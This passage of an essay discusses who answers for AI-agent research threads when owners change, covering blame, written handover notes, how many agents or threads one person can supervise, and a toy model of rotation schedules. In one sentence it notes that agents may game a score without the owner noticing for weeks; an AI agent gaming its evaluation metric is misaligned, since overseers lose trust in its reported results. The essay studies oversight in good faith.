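Someone can also be held accountable for a mistake they could not have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled protects the system's reputation and the organisation behind it.

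One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish argues that blaming the pilots drew attention away from how designers and airlines had divided the work between people and machines, though she does not deny that the pilots made errors.

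A new thread owner seems especially exposed to blame. On her first day, Kavya has full authority over the thread and almost no knowledge of it. If the other team had discovered the fault that morning, they would have called her. The blame cannot rest on the agents instead. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) argues that an agent has no career or reputation to lose.

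After a rotation, the former owner can also be blamed unfairly, because they are rarely present when the result is discussed. Jonas could easily tell everyone that Ines's rule was the whole problem, and she might not hear of this until a manager had accepted it.

The comparison with pilots is limited because the crew of flight 447 had a few minutes, while Kavya can usually pause the agents for a week, rerun an old experiment and call Ines. If she has the time and authority to do that and doesn't, she bears some of the responsibility and is no longer just a crumple zone. The danger of her becoming one is greatest when an organisation hands her a thread two days before a release and expects her to approve it.

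People can also escape blame they deserve. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns of a "moral buffer", meaning that people who act through an automated system can feel distant from what they do. An owner could tell herself that the agents chose the method and, after a rotation, that her predecessor chose the rule. An organisation has to avoid both problems, which requires knowing what each owner knew at the time.

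### Accepting a thread in writing

One answer is to make the new owner accept the thread in writing, with the right to list her doubts or refuse it. Jonas might have written this in April:

> I accept this thread from 14 April. I have rerun the baseline and read 20 repaired programs. I have not tested the scoring rule on programs that crash or never finish. I will do so by 14 May, and until then Ines answers for the rule. Nobody outside the thread should use a new method before that test.

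If the fault had appeared on 1 May, Ines would have answered for it. After 14 May, Jonas would have, because he had promised to look for exactly that problem. The other team would also have known not to use the method yet.

The experiments partly support this kind of note. Listing the ways a rule might fail resembles the warnings that helped in Kupfer and Skitka's studies, whereas a bare signature resembles the reminder of responsibility that didn't. Writing the note before anything goes wrong would also help guard against false memories. When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots how they had made their decisions, the pilots often remembered seeing signals that had not been there. Jonas could just as sincerely remember testing the rule when he hadn't.

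A cautious owner could avoid blame by writing that she has verified nothing, but readers of her note would not learn what to check. She should therefore attach a test and a date to each doubt, and after that date she answers for the result in question.

The right to refuse also does little to protect a junior researcher whose manager assigned the thread. She may sign because refusing would look weak, and her signature would then make it easier to blame her. Someone outside her line of management should hear refusals. The previous owner or the manager should keep the thread until somebody accepts it, and if nobody will, that is useful information about the thread.

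A note can't cover a fault that nobody has imagined. If neither Ines nor Jonas had any reason to expect programs that never finish, blaming either would be harsh. The organisation should answer for relying on a single scoring rule to decide whether another team could use the method.

### One name or several

Bodkin and colleagues hold that whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did. They don't require any one person to understand a whole contribution, so the people responsible for it can share the job of explaining it. At first, this position can seem to conflict with naming one owner.

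In one of their audits, a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, Ines, Jonas and Kavya would explain the contribution without having AI answer for them. Ines could take the questions about the scoring rule and Jonas those about the training method. The auditors would consider what each person understood when they approved the work and expect them to disclose anything they had learned since. Kavya's discovery in August would not count as evidence that Jonas had understood the score in May.

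If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on it. The people in the meeting would face no discipline and no mark on their performance reviews. An executive, not the researchers, would be responsible for fixing the problem. This makes honest answers more likely but leaves open what should happen to someone who was plainly careless.

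The audits would put less pressure on an individual than on a company. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 audits chosen at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. But at a company with 200 contributions that quarter, the auditors would check fewer than one in ten, so an owner could reasonably expect hers not to be audited. If she expects a successor, however, she knows that somebody will inherit her thread.

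An organisation can make one person responsible for acting when a result fails and still let several people explain it, as long as it keeps the two duties separate. The duty to act should belong to one person because members of a team can easily leave a warning for someone else to send. Explaining what went wrong may take several people. Mo proposes that research papers record who is responsible for verifying each AI contribution. A thread could keep the same kind of list, so a new owner would know whom to call about the scoring rule.

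Inside one company, a shared file would probably be enough to record who answers for a result. This is harder when agents and people in several organisations delegate work to one another. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an infrastructure for AI-run science whose aims include tracking accountability and liability.

### After publication

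Once a result is published, its authors are among the people who answer for it, whoever owns the thread now. According to *Agentic AI in Research*, guidance from Harvard's Kempner Institute, an AI institute, journals and preprint servers hold authors responsible for all of a paper's content, including what AI produced, and AI tools cannot be authors.

In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) had an AI system design three psychology studies, collect data online from 288 people, analyse the data and write the manuscripts. A complete study took an average of 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, excluding payments to participants. All three studies used the same data, so a fault in how the system collected it could undermine all of them. If such a fault were found after someone else had taken over the system, the seven human authors would still have to answer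 for the paper.

If Ines and Jonas had published the repair method in June, they would remain responsible for the paper after Kavya took over. She could stop her company from using the method, but she could not correct a paper she didn't write. She would have to tell Ines and Jonas what she had found, and tell the journal if they did nothing. She would become answerable for the result in print only if she published new work that relied on it.

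The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, asks every author to make sure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved. An author doesn't have to be able to explain every part alone to do this, but does need access to the evidence. If Ines has since left the company, she may still have to answer a reader's question about a scoring rule whose logs she can no longer open. The handover should guarantee former owners access to the records behind anything they published, or name a colleague who will check those records for them.

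## How long a turn should last and how many threads one person can own

An owner can't answer for a thread she has no time to examine. Kavya found the programs that never finish because she opened some of them, which she might not have done with five other threads to look after. An owner's workload also affects how fast she learns a new thread, so an organisation should decide how many threads a person can own before it decides how long a turn lasts.

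### How many robots one person can supervise

Robotics researchers met a similar problem when they wanted one person to supervise several machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that a person can operate effectively at once the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far, and the interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to put it right:

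fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a thread's agents can work usefully for 180 minutes and then need 30 minutes of the owner's attention. While they work, she has time for six other threads, so her fan-out is seven.

She would then be busy every minute of the day. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each thread in the example takes 30 of every 210 minutes, or 14% of the owner's time, so she could own four threads and stay below 70%.

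Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting to the formula. A robot waits when its operator is busy with another one, or when she hasn't noticed that it needs her:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the average thread waits an hour for its owner, her fan-out falls from seven to three.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, came from operators not noticing that a drone needed attention.

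One version of the software warned operators about upcoming busy periods, and they spent so much effort rearranging the schedule that they neglected drones that already needed help. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. Still, an owner of research threads could easily make the same mistake with a dashboard.

When a thread's agents stop to ask a question, the only loss is time, but if they are gaming the score, the owner may not notice for weeks.

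Fan-out also depends on how far the owner trusts her agents. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can work alone from the time a person thinks it can, and finds that the two most common earlier formulas overestimate fan-out. The further the person's estimate is from the truth, the fewer robots she can handle. In the example, an owner who checks every hour when her agents could run for three hours has a fan-out of three instead of seven. If she leaves them alone all day, they may waste most of it.

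Agents that work alone for longer don't always leave their owner with more time. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a more independent robot may need such elaborate instructions that its operator gains nothing. With research agents, the extra effort may come afterwards. If the agents run for 40 hours and their owner needs 10 hours to check the results, her fan-out is five, lower than with agents that stop every three hours.

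An organisation cannot work out how much time people will need to check agents' work from how accurate the agents are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### How many agents people run at once

Most people who use coding agents still run one at a time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied users of OpenAI's Codex during one week in June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% kept to one agent, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point.

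Those figures are peaks, and agents counted as simultaneous if their work overlapped for more than 30 seconds. Even an employee who used Codex more than 99% of their colleagues did ran about 71 hours of agent work in a day, an average of about three agents at a time. METR (2026) found lower averages among seven of its technical staff in January 2026. While they had agents running, one person averaged at least 2.32 and the others between 1.05 and 1.52, not counting helper agents started by other agents.

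Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at Microsoft for *ParallelPilot*, and three was also the usual number among them. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. One returned to a session and could not remember what they had asked for.

Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans the agents' tasks and shows which agent needs attention. They tested it on 16 developers, who each worked for 20 minutes with it and 20 minutes without. With the tool, the developers' average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and they finished 63% more tasks per minute. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment didn't require them to review the code, so it left out much of what a thread owner does.

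People may cope with more agents by checking less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking at it closely. Most said agents had lightened their workload, though many found supervising them mentally demanding.

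None of these figures is a limit on how many threads one person can own, because a thread can use many agents. The nine agents on the weak-to-strong thread needed little from the researchers while running, but left them a lot to interpret.

More capable agents may make that imbalance worse. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, ran a two-hour exercise in which three colleagues pretended to have agents that could do tasks that take a person 200 hours. One of them was soon fully occupied just understanding what the others' agents had built. Another felt like a principal investigator, and observed that many investigators lack the time to follow detailed arguments, so their laboratories can produce superficial papers. He worried less about this with agents because checking their work takes little effort. Nobody had such agents, so the exercise shows only what these researchers expected to happen.

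Two or three active threads seems a sensible starting limit for one owner. She could own more if some are waiting for long experiments, but perhaps only one if its results are hard to check. An organisation should adjust the limit based on how well owners can explain their threads. Timesheets would be a poor guide, since METR (2026) found its measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

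### When a change of owner pays for itself

A simple model can show how long a thread has to last before a change of owner is worthwhile. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

- *L* is the length of the thread in weeks.
- *r* is the number of wrong decisions the owner makes each week.
- *c* is the number of hours each wrong decision wastes per week until someone corrects it.
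- *p* is the share of wrong decisions that a new owner corrects on arrival.
- *H* is the number of hours the two owners spend on the handover.

Wasted time builds up because later work depends on the wrong decision, as with Ines's scoring rule. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists this among the ways long runs fail, where a faulty state persists and agents reuse it.

Suppose that the first owner never corrects her own wrong decisions and that the thread changes hands halfway through. By then she has made *r* × *L*/2 of them. Correcting one saves *c* hours a week for the remaining *L*/2 weeks, so the new owner saves:

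*p* × (*r* × *L*/2) × (*c* × *L*/2) = *p* × *r* × *c* × *L*² ÷ 4

The best time for a single change of owner is the midpoint, because there are fewer mistakes to correct before then and less time to benefit from correcting them afterward.

Suppose the owner of a 26-week thread makes one wrong decision every ten weeks, and each wastes five hours a week until someone corrects it. By week 13 the owner has made an average of 1.3 wrong decisions, and each would waste another 65 hours by the end of the thread. A new owner who corrected all of them at that point would save 84.5 hours. If the handover takes 40 hours, it saves time overall only if she corrects more than 47% of the mistakes. If she corrects half of them, a handover at the midpoint breaks even when the thread lasts just over 25 weeks.

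All of these are measured in researchers' hours. If a researcher's hour costs as much as five agent-hours, a decision that wastes 25 agent-hours a week has a *c* of five.

The table changes the example in one way at a time. The middle column does not subtract the handover.

| Change to the example | Hours saved if *p* is 0.5 | *p* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 0.47 |
| The handover takes 60 hours | 42 | 0.71 |
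| The first owner would correct 30% of her mistakes at the midpoint | 17 | 0.77 |
| One new owner in five adds a wrong decision on arrival | 29 | 0.63 |
| The thread lasts 13 weeks | 11 | Cannot break even |
| The thread lasts 52 weeks | 169 | 0.12 |
| Agents work twice as fast, so *L* is 13 and *c* is 10 | 21 | 0.95 |
| Agents work twice as fast and wrong decisions also come twice as often | 42 | 0.47 |

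The thread's length matters most because doubling it quadruples the saving. The first owner's ability to correct herself also matters a lot. If she would find 30% of her mistakes when given time to look, a successor who finds 50% adds only 20 percentage points, and the thread has to last 40 weeks to justify changing owners.

The audit studies leave *p* very uncertain, and nobody has measured *H* for a research thread. An organisation that can't estimate either should be wary of rotating owners on threads shorter than six months.

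Faster agents finish a thread sooner. If people keep making wrong decisions at the same weekly rate, fewer build up before the thread ends, so changing the owner is worth less. If people also decide twice as fast and make twice as many mistakes a week, changing the owner saves as much as before, but the handover has to fit into half as many weeks.

Threads may not become much shorter, though. Kwa imagines a future METR project that takes six weeks but needs only about eight hours of agent work, apart from running the tests. The rest of the time goes to experiments, human work, review and waiting for model access. Changing owners would rarely be worthwhile on such a project. Even if the new owner corrected half the mistakes, each mistake would have to waste almost 90 hours a week to justify the change.

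A thread that takes five days, like the weak-to-strong project, ends before any change of owner could help. If each owner spent 20 hours on the handover, it would take up half their working week. An organisation could still give the next thread to someone else.

Having a colleague review the thread takes less time than changing its owner. If the review takes 15 hours, it saves time overall on the 26-week thread when the reviewer finds at least 18% of the mistakes and the owner accepts the corrections.

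The model omits some benefits of rotation. The Argentine loan officers reported more honestly before any successor arrived, and a former owner can help if the current one resigns. A false result may also waste other teams' time, which would raise *c* well above five. The model also omits a drawback of rotation, the loss of what the first owner would have learned by staying.

### Several owners in a year

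On a long thread, an organisation could change owners more than once. Suppose a thread lasts 52 weeks, with the other numbers as in the original example, and each new owner corrects half of the mistakes still in it. After subtracting 40 hours for each handover, the savings are:

| Number of owners | Length of each turn | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 weeks | 129 |
| 3 | 17 weeks | 183 |
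| 4 | 13 weeks | 207 |
| 5 | 10 weeks | 215 |
| 6 | 9 weeks | 212 |

Five owners save the most, but three save 85% as much with half as many handovers. The advantage of short turns is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because a mistake that two owners have missed is likely to be hard to spot. New owners would also spend much of a ten-week turn catching up. Turns of four to six months therefore look like a better starting point for a thread that will last a year or more.

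### Dates, milestones and warning signs

The simplest schedule changes the owner on a fixed date, so she can't delay the change by hiding trouble. But the date may fall in the middle of a series of experiments, when she knows things she hasn't yet written down. She may also neglect whatever her successor can't check, as the Indian loan officers did. Setting the month in advance and drawing the exact day by lot would make such neglect harder to plan.

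Changing owners at milestones avoids interrupting a series of experiments. Good milestones are the end of a series, the start of a much more expensive run, or the point when another team wants to use the result. The new owner can then begin by repeating the main result, which someone should do at that stage anyway. However, the owner largely controls when a milestone arrives, and if she wants to keep the thread, she can keep adding experiments to the series. An organisation could prevent this by combining milestones with a time limit, so that the thread changes hands at the first milestone after four months, or at six months if none has arrived.

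Before changing a thread's owner, a manager could also wait for a warning sign, such as an unexplained jump in the score or an owner who can't say why a result passed. This avoids handovers on healthy threads. Whether it works better depends on how often the signs appear.

Suppose four of ten threads each contain a wrong decision that will waste 260 hours, and a new owner has an even chance of correcting it. Changing the owner of every thread takes 400 hours and saves 520 on average, for a net gain of 120. If only the threads with warning signs change owners, and those are three bad threads and one healthy one, the four handovers take 160 hours and save 390 on average, for a net gain of 230.

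But owners may hide the warning signs to keep their threads. If the signs then flag only one bad thread and one healthy one, the net gain falls to 50 hours, less than half the gain from the fixed date. A warning sign should therefore lead to a review of the results, and the thread should change owners only if the review finds that the current owner can't or won't fix the problem.

### Staggering the changes

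Whichever schedule an organisation chooses, it shouldn't change every owner at once. Suppose six researchers own 12 threads. If all 12 change hands together and each handover takes 40 hours, the total is 480 hours, or a fortnight's work for all six. Spreading the handovers over a six-month turn means about one every two weeks, so most people can go on with their research.

An organisation can also stagger changes within a thread by giving it two owners and replacing one at a time. If each owner serves six months and one is replaced every three months, somebody always has at least three months' experience of the thread. This resembles the pair rotation at Pivotal, with much longer turns. One of the two should still be responsible for acting if a result fails.

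Overlap on this scale conflicts with the limit on workload. The six researchers in the example own two threads each, but they would own four each if every thread had two owners. Sharing a thread would reduce each owner's work on it by less than half, because both have to understand the results. If four threads are too many, the organisation has to run fewer threads or assign second owners only to those that other teams depend on. For the rest, an overlap of a week or two at each change would be a less time-consuming compromise.

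### Why auditors serve five years and engineers a week

In other fields, turns range from minutes to years. Much of the difference comes from how long it takes to finish a piece of work and see whether it was done well.

| Work | Typical turn | One piece of work |
|---|---|---|
| Leading a US company's audit | Up to 5 years | A yearly audit |
| Lending to farmers at the Indian bank | About 3 years | A 12-month loan |
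| On-call duty at Google | About a week | An incident that takes about six hours |
| Pair programming at Silver Platter | 90 minutes | A short programming task |

An audit partner who left after six months might not finish a single audit, while an engineer on call can resolve several incidents in a week. Silver Platter's programmers often left a task before it was done, but a colleague who knew the work stayed on it.

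The length of a turn should also depend on how long the owner needs to learn the work. New audit partners put in extra hours during their first year, and the benefit can last for the next four. A week on call is long enough for Google's engineers because they prepare before their first shift and stay on the team afterwards. A new thread owner usually starts from nothing, so the engineers' week is a poor guide to how long her turn should last.

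The five-year limit is also a poor guide. Few AI-run threads will last that long, and there is no reason to think five years is the best length even for auditors, since Gipper and colleagues found little relation between a partner's time with a client and the quality of the audit.

In research, one piece of work could be a series of experiments and a test of its main result on new data. If each piece takes three weeks, an owner with a four-month turn can complete five and learn from how the early ones turned out. Agents might cut each piece to three days, in which case five would take just over two weeks. The owner would still need time to understand the thread, so her turn should not get shorter just because the experiments do, unless agents also speed up her learning.
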